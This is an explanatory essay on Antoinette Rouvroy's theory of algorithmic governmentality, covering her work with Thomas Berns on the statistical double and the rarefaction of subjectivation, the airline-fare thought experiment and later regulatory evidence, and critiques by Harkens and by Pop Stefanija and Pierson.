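# Antoinette Rouvroy on the rarefaction of the subject and the statistical double

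## Who Antoinette Rouvroy is and the ideas she starts from

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian legal philosopher who studies how companies and public authorities use data to govern people. She argues that this kind of government never has to address the person, because it works on fragments smaller than a person, such as a click or a location, and on profiles larger than a person, which combine many people's data. In her view, people governed this way remain subjects, but they have fewer occasions to become subjects.

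Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns called this way of governing algorithmic governmentality. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) define it as a rationality that rests on automatically collecting, combining and analysing massive quantities of data to model, anticipate and affect in advance what people might do. Those who govern this way deal with a "statistical double" of each person. The two philosophers describe the effect on the processes by which someone becomes a subject as *raréfaction*, a thinning out. They reject as false other critics' hypothesis of "desubjectivation", the outright undoing of subjects. Rouvroy (2014) made the claim in English in a lecture abstract, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique*, which refers to individuals "whose opportunities for subjectivation have become increasingly scarce".

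### Career and collaboration with Berns

Rouvroy trained as a lawyer and received a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence in 2006, with a thesis on human genetics and justice. A Council of Europe biography describes her research from 2000 to 2005 as a study of how an exaggerated faith in predictive genetics and a neoliberal approach to government supported each other. This research led to her book *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance* (2007).

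Rouvroy's work on genetics matters for her later work on data. In a footnote to *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), an article on data, Rouvroy and Berns recall how enthusiasts for the new genetics treated the genome as a "memory of the future". Predictive medicine invited healthy people to adapt their way of life, and even their decisions about having children, to risks in their genes. Meanwhile, the social and environmental inequalities that also help to explain who falls ill received less attention. Rouvroy and Berns apply the same phrase to digital records. In both cases, an institution treats someone according to a prediction which that person could not have made and cannot perceive.

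Rouvroy has worked at the University of Namur's research centre on information, law and society (CRIDS) since 2007, and has held a research post from the FNRS, Belgium's national fund for scientific research, since 2008. The post is permanent, and the university's *Antoinette Rouvroy* page still lists her as an FNRS researcher and as the teacher of a course on digital ethics in 2026–2027. According to the university's research portal, she was also on the team that worked on a draft Council of Europe recommendation on data protection and profiling in 2008 and 2009, and she joined the foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2012.

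Berns brought a history of statistics to the partnership. His *Gouverner sans gouverner* ("governing without governing", 2009) goes back to the end of the sixteenth century, when the first plans for a census of people and their wealth set off an open debate about whether such counting was tyrannical. The joint texts repeatedly sum up the tendency he traced as a shift from governing reality to governing *from* reality, in which rulers act as though the facts themselves called for the measures taken. From 2013 to 2017, Rouvroy and Berns led a research project on algorithmic governmentality and the "new factories of the subject".

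### What Foucault meant by government

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) coined the term "governmentality" and used "government" to mean much more than the work of ministers and parliaments. In his essay "The Subject and Power" (1982, reproduced on foucault.info), he defines the exercise of power as a way in which some actions "structure the field of other possible actions". Rouvroy (2013) adopts this definition in *The end(s) of critique* and points out that search engine operators, employers, insurers, parents and schoolteachers all govern, to the extent that they frame what others can perceive and do.

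Government in this sense depends on knowledge. Nobody can frame what others may do without some idea of what they could do and what would tempt or deter them. In a small community, neighbours have that knowledge. Rouvroy and Berns argue in the 2010 article that humans can no longer have it when the governed population is large, mobile and very mixed, and they see automated prediction mainly as a response to this problem. They also mention more mundane motives, including the cost of the security staff whom authorities had posted at strategic sites since September 2001.

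Foucault also distinguished three ways of exercising power: law, discipline and security. He introduced them on 11 January 1978, in the first lecture of the course published as *Security, Territory, Population*. One of his examples was theft. A legislator forbids theft and sets a penalty. A disciplinary institution such as a prison watches the thief, sets a timetable and tries to produce someone who no longer steals. An official who thinks in terms of security asks how many thefts to expect in a year, what it would cost to prevent them and how many the town can tolerate, and may then change the street lighting. In the passage that Rouvroy and Berns quote, Foucault says that law forbids, discipline prescribes, and security, without doing either, responds to something real so as to cancel it, limit it or slow it down.

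Law, discipline and security differ in what they require of the person. A law presupposes someone who can understand it and can still break it, at the risk of punishment. Discipline requires someone who adopts a norm and judges themselves by it. Security requires neither, because it works by changing people's surroundings. Better street lighting, for example, deters a thief who has never heard of the policy.

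Of the arts of governing that Foucault described, algorithmic government plainly resembles security most. In 2010, however, Rouvroy and Berns called it "incommensurable" with those arts. *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), the English version of their *Réseaux* article, calls it "quite close" to his security apparatuses and presents what is new about it as further breaks within that model. The later wording is more defensible, but one real difference remains. Foucault's security officials managed populations, whereas the 2010 article describes a government concerned mainly with predicted behaviour and little with individual bodies or populations.

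### How someone becomes a subject

"Subjectivation" is the process by which a person becomes a subject. The term makes sense only if people are not subjects from the start. Rouvroy draws on a line of thinkers who hold that a person becomes a subject by responding to something, such as a call, an accusation, a norm, or a question about what they have done.

Foucault's example is religious confession. In lectures at Louvain in 1981, he observed that whoever confesses undertakes to be what they say they are. A penitent who admits to envy reports a fact, but also has to live from then on as someone who has admitted it. Rouvroy and Berns add that the confessional in this way "manufactures" a person who examines their own soul, desires and intentions. They do not idealize the confessional, which was an instrument of power that worked by making people look at themselves.

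The courtroom is the example that Rouvroy, a lawyer, cares about most. A trial takes place after the fact and requires the accused to recall what happened and explain their motives. They may also plead mitigating circumstances or argue that the law itself is unjust. If the judge publicly agrees that the law is unjust, the legislature may come under pressure to change it. None of this could happen if the accused had been physically unable to disobey, which is why Rouvroy and Berns count the possibility of disobedience among the things the legal system tacitly relies on.

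Rouvroy takes the general principle from the American philosopher Judith Butler, author of *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005). As Rouvroy reads Butler, people make themselves subjects by giving an account of what they have done, whether or not the account is true. A defendant who lies about a motive becomes a subject just as an honest one does, so Rouvroy does not have to claim that people know why they act.

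Rouvroy does not have to claim that people were ever autonomous. She regards the rational, self-governing individual of liberal theory as a useful, perhaps necessary, legal fiction, and says of the subject that "there has never been anything to be nostalgic about". She wants to protect a set of scenes (the court, the legislature, the theatre, the laboratory) in which somebody has to appear and answer, so objecting that profiling cannot take away an autonomy nobody possessed does not refute her. Although "rarefaction" sounds like a quantity, neither she nor Berns counts such scenes now or in the past. They infer the scarcity from how profiling works.

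### The average man, convention and the dividual

Governments compiled statistics on their populations long before computers, so Rouvroy and Berns need to explain what has changed. They do this by comparison with the "average man" of Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian astronomer and statistician who proposed a "social physics" in the 1830s. The average man was both a description and an ideal. Quetelet wrote that someone who united all the average man's qualities would represent everything great, beautiful and good. Real people resemble the type only in some respects, so the average man matches nobody exactly. Rouvroy and Berns see an advantage in this, because a person could take a stand against a figure so obviously too average to be anyone in particular.

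Rouvroy and Berns take a second point of comparison from the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières, to whose memory they dedicated their 2013 article. He argued that official statistics rest on conventions of equivalence, which are agreements to treat different cases as the same, rather than simply reflecting a prior reality. Before anyone can calculate an unemployment rate, for example, somebody has to decide whether a student looking for evening work counts as unemployed, or a man of sixty who has given up looking. People who argue about jobs use the rate as common ground, but they can also argue about the rate itself. Desrosières thought this double role a serious difficulty for public debate. Rouvroy and Berns agree, but they also think debate needs it, and they maintain that data mining no longer rests on any such convention. They therefore describe algorithmic government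 as "a-normative", meaning independent of any norm fixed in advance, and this is part of why they worry about the loss of a common world.

A third idea, borrowed from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, concerns the unit that power acts on. The word "individual" literally means something that cannot be divided. In a short 1990 essay on "societies of control", Deleuze wrote of "dividual" matter, and one of his examples was a new medicine "without doctor or patient" that picks out potential patients and groups at risk. The doctor in such a system manages a code instead of examining a sick body. Rouvroy and Berns use "dividual" for a person whom data systems have split into many partial, changing and perhaps contradictory records. A dividual has no single biography and no inner life that anyone could appeal to. Rouvroy and Berns insist that the people concerned can still reflect, though power no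 longer works chiefly through that ability.

### Data mining and profiling

Data mining is the automated search of large databases for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Rouvroy uses a definition from a 2004 report by the United States General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress, in which analysts apply statistical and database techniques to uncover "hidden patterns and subtle relationships in data" and infer rules for predicting future results. The purposes listed in the report include improving services, detecting fraud and finding terrorists. Traditional statisticians gather figures to test a hypothesis, whereas data miners derive their hypotheses from the figures. These hypotheses are correlations, which show that two things occur together but not why.

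Profiling uses those correlations to infer characteristics of a person that cannot be observed, present or future, from ones that can, with a margin of error. Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 past loans, of which 4,000 went unpaid, a default rate of 4 per cent. Data mining identifies 2,000 borrowers who applied at night, from an old telephone, within a year of moving house, and 240 of them, or 12 per cent, defaulted. The lender now treats that combination as a risk profile. The next applicant who fits it receives a 12 per cent risk score and a more expensive loan, even though 88 per cent of the earlier borrowers who fitted it repaid their loans and no one at the lender knows what moving house or telephones have to do with default. The applicant may have a good reason for applying at night, but the procedure does not include asking for it.

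Rouvroy and Berns argue in their 2010 article that a profile does not identify any individual, and that the profiler assigns the same prediction to everybody who matches it, whatever their life story. They note that tax authorities already kept profiles of typical fraudsters.

### The main texts

Rouvroy has developed the argument over more than fifteen years, in French and English and often for a particular occasion.

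- **2009.** With Berns, "Détecter et prévenir" ("Detecting and Preventing"), for a collection on self-government and public action, and "Le corps statistique" ("The Statistical Body").
- **2010.** With Berns, *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* ("The New Statistical Power"), in the journal *Multitudes*.
- **2013.** With Berns, *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, in the journal *Réseaux*.
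- **2013.** *The end(s) of critique*, her chapter in a volume on privacy and due process edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries. In November she lectured under a similar title at Society of the Query #2, a conference on web search.
- **2014.** A seminar with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou in Paris on 7 October. The text appeared in French as Rouvroy and Stiegler's *Le régime de vérité numérique* (2015) and in English as Rouvroy and Stiegler's *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016).
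- **2020.** "Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics", which the Green European Journal's *Antoinette Rouvroy* page dates to 27 March.
- **2021.** A debate with the sociologist Alain Ehrenberg about humans and machines in *L'information psychiatrique*, listed on Cairn.info's *Antoinette Rouvroy* page.
- **2025.** "Force sans loi" ("Force without Law"), in the journal *Le Portique*, and "Le réalisme algorithmique" ("Algorithmic Realism"), in a critical vocabulary of artificial intelligence.

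## How data about people comes to stand in for them

Rouvroy's thesis, at its strongest, is that an institution can carry a decision about someone from the first recorded click to the final effect without needing that person to agree to, explain or obey anything. Rouvroy and Berns argue for it in their 2013 *Réseaux* article by dividing algorithmic government into three stages: collecting traces, mining them for correlations, and acting on behaviour. They separate the stages only for analysis, since in practice companies and authorities record how people respond to the third stage and use those records as data for the first.

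### From traces to action

The process begins with collection. Governments gather data for security and to manage spending, companies for marketing and stock control, and scientists for research, while individuals publish a good deal about themselves unprompted. By default, collectors keep as much as they can, often before anyone knows how it will be used. Rouvroy and Berns describe the traces as abandoned rather than handed over. Someone who lingers over a pair of shoes on a website is not deliberately telling the shop anything, as they would be if they filled in a form. Consent is therefore weak. A single trace seems too trivial to withhold, and nobody can say what use the person would be consenting to, because the use depends on correlations that nobody has found yet.

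The triviality of traces such as location records also makes them look more trustworthy than people's own accounts, since people lie or misremember. Rouvroy and Berns mention software that turns facial movements and skin colour into data, to judge whether a shop display attracts customers or whether a passenger looks suspicious. The operator learns something about the passenger's feelings without asking the passenger. At Rouvroy and Stiegler's 2014 seminar, Rouvroy added that "raw" data takes a lot of work to produce. Data scientists strip out the context, and with it whatever the trace meant in the life of the person who left it.

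In the second stage, analysts mine the data without needing a prior hypothesis about why, say, borrowers default, so the borrowers have no explanation of their behaviour to dispute or correct. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy calls this "data behaviourism", which produces knowledge about future preferences and conduct "without considering the subject's psychological motivations, speeches or narratives". The name recalls the behaviourist psychologists, who studied what people do and left aside what they think. Rouvroy claims that institutions now rely less on motives and causes when they predict, regulate and explain, not that people no longer have motives or that events no longer have causes.

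Rouvroy and Berns accept the use of correlations, but they want those who use them to stay doubtful, to distinguish correlation from cause, and never to base a decision that seriously affects someone on automated processing alone. The 1995 European data protection directive already protected people against such decisions, but it covered only data about identified or identifiable people, and profiling can use anonymous data. The weakest part of their account is the claim that there is no prior hypothesis, because somebody has to decide that default, fraud or a purchase is worth predicting, as Rouvroy and Berns had themselves acknowledged in *Le corps statistique* (2009).

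In the third stage, companies act on the profiles. A bank grants or refuses credit, an insurer sets a premium, a shop suggests a purchase. Unlike a legislature, a company need not announce a rule in advance. It changes a person's surroundings, such as which offers appear and at what price. The person receives no command to obey or refuse. Rouvroy and Berns expect more of this as sensors spread and surroundings adapt in real time. They also see why people find it attractive. A detailed enough profile seems to do without crude social categories and to put everyone on an equal footing, "the businessman and the cleaning lady, the Sikh and the Icelander".

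### The fare to Pisa

Rouvroy and Berns illustrate the third stage with a plane ticket. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, and an airline's website shows a fare of 180 euros. The traveller finds this rather high, spends half an hour looking elsewhere and finds nothing cheaper, but on returning to the airline's website sees that the fare is now 230 euros. On their account, the airline has inferred from the browsing and the close departure date that this person really needs the ticket, and has profiled them as a "captive traveller". If the traveller changes computer and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the fare is 180 euros again.

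Rouvroy and Berns call the consequences in this case relatively trivial. They care more about how the extra 50 euros affects the buyer. The seller counts on the rise to alarm the buyer into purchasing before the price climbs further. Someone who reacts to the alarm buys without working out what they want and what it is worth to them. Rouvroy and Berns see this as the company fitting the customer's desires to what it has to sell, though marketers call it personalisation.

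They cite no measurement for this. They introduce the fare with "let's say" and don't name the airline. They make the general claim that some travel sites already price this way in the French conditional, a form used for unconfirmed reports.

The best later evidence comes from Italy, where the competition authority (AGCM) opened an inquiry in November 2023 into pricing algorithms on domestic routes to and from Sicily and Sardinia. For its final report, *Algoritmi di prezzo nel trasporto aereo passeggeri sulle rotte nazionali* (2025), investigators created fictitious users and checked the prices that airlines showed them. They found essentially no sign that airlines adjusted fares to a customer's device, operating system or browsing history. The airlines still used a traditional method, in which managers define fare classes in advance and then assign tickets to them according to demand and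 how full the plane is. Several were trying out artificial intelligence, but only for a limited number of functions or routes.

These findings suggest a more ordinary explanation for the fare to Pisa. A cheap fare class can sell out in half an hour, and late bookings cost more anyway. On the Sicilian routes, passengers who booked more than a month ahead paid about 53 per cent less on average than those who booked in the final week. The return to 180 euros on a second computer is harder to explain this way. But the AGCM also found that airlines sometimes run A/B tests, in which they randomly show each user one of two or more prices for the same flight to estimate how demand responds to price. A traveller with two computers could easily mistake such a test for profiling. Like profiling, an A/B test does not address the person, but it needs no statistical double because the airline assigns the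 prices at random.

In the United States, the federal consumer protection agency, the FTC, is still investigating whether prices vary from one person to the next because of loyalty programmes or the analysis of personal data. In October it ordered major airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information on personalised pricing (FTC, 2026). The nine recipients include Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber and Walmart (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Delta and JetBlue deny using personalised prices, according to a German aviation site's report, *US-Behörde verlangt von Delta, United und Jetblue Auskunft über personalisierte Preise*. Delta has 45 days from receiving the order to respond (95.5 WSB, 2026, *FTC seeks answers from Delta about how it sets flight prices*), so its deadline falls around mid-December. The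 airlines' trade group told Congress in June that it would support a ban on "surveillance pricing", but insisted that no airline practises it (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*).

The fare to Pisa is therefore best read as a thought experiment. The wider thesis can hold without it, because lenders and insurers do score applicants. But Rouvroy and Berns lose a vivid illustration of their boldest claim about the third stage, that a company can provoke a purchase before the buyer has formed a desire for it.

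### The statistical body and the statistical double

The statistical body is a single set of correlations that draws on everybody's traces, changes with each new one, and belongs to nobody in particular. In 2009 Rouvroy and Berns described it as the result of a "political" reduction of people to correlations, without regard to intentions or even causes. The statistical double is the combination of correlations that happens to apply to one person, which an institution uses when it deals with them. In the example of the lender who mines past loans, the loan records and the patterns in them are a small piece of the statistical body. A double appears only when somebody who fits the risk profile applies, and the lender treats that applicant as a 12 per cent risk. Rouvroy and Berns don't always keep to this distinction, and sometimes write of a double of reality as a whole.

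Since the correlations come mostly from other people's data, keeping one's own data private offers limited protection. Rouvroy pointed out in 2014 that even someone who never goes online has neighbours who do, and that others can infer a lot from the neighbours. This helps explain why Rouvroy and Berns argue in the *Réseaux* article that our fundamental problem is that our statistical double is too detached from us, rather than that we lose something that belonged to us or have to give up private information. They write that we have no "relation" with the double, yet institutions need only the double to act effectively.

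Their comparison with theft shows what they mean by a relation. Someone whose diary is stolen knows what is missing and can object, and objecting makes them a subject who resists. An applicant with a 12 per cent risk score has much less to object to, because the lender took nothing, the facts about the telephone and the move are correct, and the score describes a group whose members have never met.

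At the seminar with Stiegler, Rouvroy imagined a graver case, in which life insurers search online forums to find victims of domestic violence who are looking for support. A woman who writes there is telling other people what has happened to her. The insurer treats her message as a sign of early death rather than as her account of herself, and refuses to cover her, as if she were "almost already dead".

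Rouvroy and Berns consider one possible exception to their claim that people have "no relation" to their statistical doubles: the "Quantified Self" movement, whose members measure and track their own lives. They compare self-tracking to confession, since in both a person conducts a dialogue with themselves with outside help. They conclude that the claim stands, because self-trackers are already reflective and are taking the technology back for their own use. Their own example of a traveller who switches computers to get a lower fare is harder to reconcile with the claim. The traveller is trying to escape a picture they suspect the airline has of them, which is already a relation to their double, if an ill-informed one. "No relation" is therefore too strong as a general statement. Berns was more careful in an interview, Ouishare's *Govern by numbers to rule better*, where he said that individuals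 under algorithmic government "exercise little reflexivity" and are "not yet" its subjects.

### Scarcity rather than destruction

Rouvroy and Berns reject "desubjectivation" because they think algorithmic government is indifferent to individuals, and indifference alone does not stop anyone from being a subject. On social networks, many people even work harder than ever at being someone. They also reject the marketers' opposite claim that personalised services put the individual at the centre of everything. They do not regard every automated choice as a loss, since someone spared a string of trivial decisions may have more attention left for interesting or altruistic things.

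Rouvroy uses "rarefaction" to mean that there are fewer occasions on which a person has to answer for himself. The clearest example she gave in 2014 does not involve data. The French philosopher Louis Althusser killed his wife in 1980 and never stood trial, because a judge found him not criminally responsible. Rouvroy reads his autobiography as a melancholy meditation on the missing trial, which might have allowed him to find himself again in what he had done. Althusser could still write a book about himself, but he had no place where he had to answer and others had to listen.

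Because Rouvroy is defending occasions of this kind, she can give up the autonomous individual of liberal theory without much regret. In 2009 she and Berns even wondered whether the statistical body might be a good opportunity to stop believing in such an individual. They suggested judging autonomy instead by whether people can give an account, to themselves and to others, of the reasons, impulses or causes that make them act.

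Rouvroy quotes the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Cléro in *The end(s) of critique* to explain why the law still needs the fiction of such a person. Cléro accepts that the person may be a fiction but sees no way to reorganise law and ethics without it. Rouvroy describes what people lose as a deprivation "which does not have as its opposite, the possession of oneself", so giving people stronger ownership of their data would not give them the hearing they lack.

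### How the wording changed from 2009 to 2014

The texts are less consistent about the word "subject" than the term "rarefaction" suggests. In 2009 Rouvroy and Berns held that statistical government still presupposes people who can reflect. They argued that power, unlike violence, can be exercised only over beings capable of resisting. The assumption that people can reflect also made statistical government look gentle, since it seemed to rely on their self-control and common sense. Rouvroy and Berns quote William Petty, one of the first demographers, who promised in the seventeenth century that knowledge of the population would support an "honest and harmless policy". But they added that such reflection could now do without real intention or any question about ends.

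In 2010 Rouvroy and Berns repeated the point about reflection and added that data mining produces "new subjects", the infra-individual fragments that act collectively once somebody correlates them. A click cannot reflect or answer for itself, so "subject" here can only mean whatever government works on. Rouvroy used the word in the same sense in her 2013 chapter, but applied it to the single mass that the fragments form, writing that the only "subject" algorithmic governmentality needs is the statistical body. She also wrote that profiling leaves people "no occasion" to become subjects, although in the *Réseaux* article of the same year she and Berns said only that occasions were becoming rare.

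Rouvroy made the claim most starkly in the 2014 seminar, where she said "There is no longer any subject in fact" and that the very notion of a subject was "being completely eliminated". Taken literally, this contradicts rarefaction, since whatever is scarce still exists. The context softens the claim. She had just described automatic detection replacing the judgement of customs officers, and marketers relying on alerts instead of reasons. "You no longer ever appear," she went on, which describes what happens inside such procedures. In the same talk she spoke of the "recalcitrance of human life" to excessive organisation, which suggests she thought there were still subjects who could resist it.

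The two claims can be reconciled. An automated loan decision may give the applicant no occasion to give an account of themselves. If insurers and border authorities adopt similar procedures, such occasions become rarer over the applicant's life, though courts and parliaments still provide them. Rouvroy does not put it this way, and her remark about the notion of the subject goes further than this reading allows. Her position did not simply harden over time, since her 2014 English lecture abstract kept to the more defensible language of scarcity.

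One change is more than a change of vocabulary. In the 2009 and 2010 texts, people's ability to reflect made statistical government seem legitimate. By 2013, Rouvroy and Berns were describing a practice that proceeds as if people had already agreed, and they saw this as a possible decline in the kind of reflection through which people become subjects.

### Whether the predictions have to be right

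Rouvroy writes in the 2013 chapter that whether algorithms make valid predictions is "not really crucial" for her purposes. She asks which efforts of perceiving, judging and debating people avoid by relying on algorithms, and what is lost as a result. Rouvroy and Berns had already argued in 2009, when many of the devices were still prototypes, that proof of their validity would make little difference to their effect on norms. In 2010 they argued similarly that people can govern in the name of objectivity even if it is an illusion.

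Rouvroy is right in her central claim that institutions bypass the person. The loan applicant gets no chance to make a case, whether the 12 per cent figure is accurate or worthless.

Other parts of the argument depend on the techniques changing what people do. Rouvroy and Berns say that altered surroundings make disobedience ever less likely and that alarms trigger purchases before the buyer has reflected. An inaccurate prediction can still have large effects if an institution trusts it, but if travellers see a higher fare and think it over, the fare has not bypassed their reflection. When Rouvroy sets aside the question of whether "it works", she treats the accuracy of a prediction and the effect of acting on it as one issue, though her argument requires the effect but not the accuracy. It also requires institutions to use the technique, which is why the Italian findings count against the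 example of the fare to Pisa.

Accuracy matters for another reason, which Rouvroy mentions only in a footnote. She says that the proportion of false positives is impossible to assess when a system exists to prevent things. A lender who turns away everyone with a certain profile never learns which of them would have repaid. Rouvroy and Berns add that people who screen for fraud or terrorism do not regard false alarms as failures, because they aim to miss no true case. Mistakes can then go unnoticed because the people concerned had no chance to prove the prediction wrong. The hearing that Rouvroy values as an occasion to become a subject would also test the prediction, so accuracy matters more to her case than she allows.

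"Impossible" is too strong, though. A lender could grant loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and count how many repay, much as airlines test fares on random customers. A court or regulator with the power to order such a trial could challenge the profile without first understanding how the lender built it.

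## Does profiling bypass people or shape who they become?

A lender can score people by their phones and moving dates without asking them anything. But an applicant who has paid too much for a loan may hear that night-time applications look bad and apply at noon next time. A driver who knows that her insurer measures every sharp turn may start to take corners slowly, and after a year may think of herself as a careful driver. If many people behave like this, profiling does not simply bypass them, because they are measuring themselves against a norm, which on Rouvroy's own account is one way of becoming a subject.

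### Hyper-subjects

Rouvroy's 2013 chapter contains her firmest denial that profiling makes subjects. In it she contrasts algorithmic government with neoliberalism, by which she means a way of governing that urges everyone to perform and to enjoy as much as possible. People take this demand to heart, so they run their lives like a business, evaluate their own progress and never finish the project of "becoming themselves". Rouvroy calls them "hyper-subjects". Algorithmic government, by contrast, "does not produce any kind of subject". Software that screens people for fraud or likely purchases does not require them to produce anything, including a self.

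Some scholars of surveillance fear that people will conform in advance if they think someone is watching. Rouvroy, by contrast, suggests that profiling lowers this risk. People can broadly understand the norms that visible surveillance implies, so they can compare themselves with others and adjust, but nobody can read the norm in a profile and adjust to it. This is a claim about behaviour that evidence could refute.

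In the *Réseaux* article of the same year, however, Rouvroy and Berns say that social networks produce hyper-subjects too. For a good many users, they write, producing a self has become an obsession and even a reason for living. This looks like a contradiction, since the companies that run these networks also profile their users. Rouvroy and Berns address it in an aside, saying that the networks probably have this effect because they are full of signs that mean something to their users.

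The aside relies on a distinction between signs and signals, taken largely from the philosophers Félix Guattari and Maurizio Lazzarato. A sign needs someone to interpret it, while a signal sets off a response, and a machine can calculate with it regardless of what it means. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself on social media at the end of a marathon. Her friends may see pride in it, or a reply to someone who said she would never finish, and she chose the picture with their reactions in mind. The company's software records the time, the place, the phone model and how long each friend looked, without interpreting what the race meant to her. While she uses the photograph to show her friends who she is, it also adds to the correlations that companies use to profile her and everybody else.

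Guattari's example was a driver lost in a daydream, whose reflexes handle the car until some signal brings their attention back to the road. Lazzarato concludes that the two mechanisms work on different parts of a person. Signs give people roles and get them to speak, whereas signals set perceptions and emotions to work like components of a machine. Rouvroy (2017) later made a similar point in a lecture published as *Penser le sujet comme puissance*. She said that everyone wears social masks, and that she was not the same person in front of that audience as with her children. Data collection bypasses the masks because it draws on all these settings at once.

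So the two claims of 2013 are compatible, as long as one concerns what users do among themselves and the other what companies do with the traces. But users can also see the results of the calculation. The runner sees how many people liked her photograph, notices which pictures do well and posts more of that sort. The software processed the likes as signals, but she read them as a sign and responded. The distinction between signs and signals therefore protects Rouvroy's thesis only where people don't see the results, which is mostly the case with fraud scores but mostly not the case on social networks.

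### Harkens's objection

In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, the legal scholar Adam Harkens (2018) rejects Rouvroy's contrast between algorithmic government and neoliberalism altogether. He starts from a distinction drawn by the social theorists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose. Rationalities of government are ways of thinking that make reality calculable, and technologies of government are the people, techniques and instruments that put this thinking into practice. Harkens classes algorithms as instruments that can serve any political rationality, and he thinks they suit neoliberalism ideally. On this view, Rouvroy has contrasted an instrument with one of the rationalities it can serve.

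The tool suits neoliberalism because it allows what Miller and Rose call "government at a distance", in which calculations made in one place guide actions in another without a direct command. In car insurance, for example, a box in the car records how someone drives, and the insurer compares the record with what is normal and charges careful drivers less, without ordering anyone to slow down. According to Harkens, neoliberal government encourages people to act as entrepreneurs of their own lives and to treat each choice as a financial risk. He therefore uses Rouvroy's own phrase to contradict her, arguing that neoliberal algorithmic government does produce the "subjects it needs", because it needs only people who take part in the market with "a modicum of self-knowledge", whether or not that knowledge is accurate.

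Rouvroy and Berns would not accept the classification, since they define algorithmic governmentality as a rationality in its own right. Harkens's conclusion also relies on too broad a definition of a subject. If taking part in a market is nearly enough to make someone a subject, then so is buying a plane ticket, and Rouvroy never denied that people take part in markets. The example of the driver with the box supports the conclusion better than the definition does, because that driver knows there is a standard, can compare their own conduct with it, and can ignore it if they accept the consequences.

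Harkens's examples from criminal justice fit Rouvroy's view better than his own. In Broward County, Florida, courts used risk scores that a private company, Northpointe, calculated from 137 questions by a method it refused to disclose. A high score could lead to higher bail or a longer sentence. Defendants can hardly manage themselves by a standard that nobody will explain to them. In Harkens's account, the people who change are mostly those who use the software. Law firms screen out financially risky cases, and police forces send officers where a program predicts crime. Algorithmic government may shape these professionals while bypassing the people they profile. Harkens presents his paper as conceptual and proposes that researchers talk to lawyers, judges and defendants, which is how this suggestion could be tested.

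### The calculable individual

Rouvroy had changed her position two years before Harkens published. In *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, a short article that she presents as preliminary and uncertain intuitions, Rouvroy (2016) describes algorithmic government as a radical form of neoliberalism, "purified" of anything that might interrupt it, including people who hold back from doing all they could. She also concedes that it "produces" subjectivities of a very particular kind. It scatters the individual across profiles as a consumer, a potential fraudster and a more or less reliable employee, and makes the individual endlessly calculable and comparable. Everyone competes with everyone else, and no norm of merit, need or fairness limits the competition. In the 2017 lecture, Rouvroy said that algorithmic processes prolong and intensify neoliberal government.

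Rouvroy and Berns hinted at this in 2013, when they wrote that profiling now aims to make everyone "truly themselves" instead of excluding people who depart from the average. They also wrote that refusing to be governed might come to mean refusing oneself. This is very close to the hyper-subject's project of becoming oneself.

With this concession, Rouvroy withdraws the claim that algorithmic government produces no subject of any kind. The concession does not undermine her argument about rarefaction, because the individual she describes in 2016 no longer has to give an account of himself. In "The Subject and Power", Foucault gave the word "subject" two meanings: someone under another's control, and someone tied to their own identity by conscience or self-knowledge. Rouvroy's calculable individual is a subject in the first sense. She and Harkens largely agree on this, but they disagree about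 whether profiling also works through what people know and think about themselves.

Rouvroy has not changed her position on this. In 2017 she spoke of "a personalisation without a person", using online bookselling as her example. Customers get recommendations based on what other buyers of the same book liked, and feel in good company. But they will never meet those buyers, and they have not had to say, or even work out, what they themselves wanted to read.

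### People who see their profiles

The opposing view is that people form an idea of how software profiles them and act on it. Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, adopt much of Rouvroy's analysis, including her claim that people have no chance to give an account of themselves. But they also cite an argument by Weiskopf and Hansen that people may come to comply "with what they think and anticipate algorithms or the designers of algorithms are expecting". This is the conformity in advance that Rouvroy thought profiling would reduce.

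People's beliefs about profiling can shape them even when those beliefs are wrong. A jobseeker who fills her CV with keywords because a friend said that software looks for them has changed how she presents herself, even if a human reads every application. Rouvroy argues that people cannot conform to a norm they cannot read. But they can conform to rumours about it, and an unreadable norm probably produces more rumours than a published one.

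Rouvroy and Berns anticipated part of this objection when they compared the self-trackers of the "Quantified Self" movement to penitents. They even allowed that an algorithmic subject might have more in common with the confessing sinner than with the citizen before the law. But they set self-trackers aside as people who already reflect on themselves and claim the technology for their own use. In their view, the self-trackers' awareness of the norm is foreign to the "non-relation" that individuals can have "at this stage" with their statistical double.

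If earlier reflection disqualifies the self-tracker, it also disqualifies the penitent, who arrives at the confessional with some notion of sin and some wish to be better. Yet the penitent is one of Rouvroy and Berns's main examples of how subjects come about. The point about private use was fair in 2013, when they could call such experiments rare. It does not cover the driver whose insurer supplies the box, because the driver watches the same measurements that the insurer uses to set the price. The words "at this stage" do matter, however, because they limit the non-relation to a claim about how things stood in 2013, which later research can check.

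Pop Stefanija and Pierson's study is a start. Over three months in 2020, they guided 47 participants in examining the data that one of eight platforms held on them. The platforms included Facebook, Google, Spotify, Tinder and TikTok. Participants filled in a survey, used European data protection law to request their data, and explored the platforms' tools for seeing, for example, what the company had inferred about them. Each kept a diary of what they did and thought, structured around 15 questions. Pop Stefanija and Pierson wanted to know what people would need to have more control over these systems. They describe users' current agency as "as-if" or "pseudo", and propose "agency affordances", possibilities for action that designers and society would have to provide.

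Both sides can cite this study. The researchers arranged the encounter because they expected that people would otherwise answer in the abstract or from mistaken assumptions, and they describe seeking such knowledge as a privilege because it takes so much time and skill. This supports Rouvroy and Berns, because if people need a legal request and a research team to have a relation with their double, most have no such relation. But the encounter also shows that the non-relation is not built into profiling, since people can look at what a company has inferred about them and think about it.

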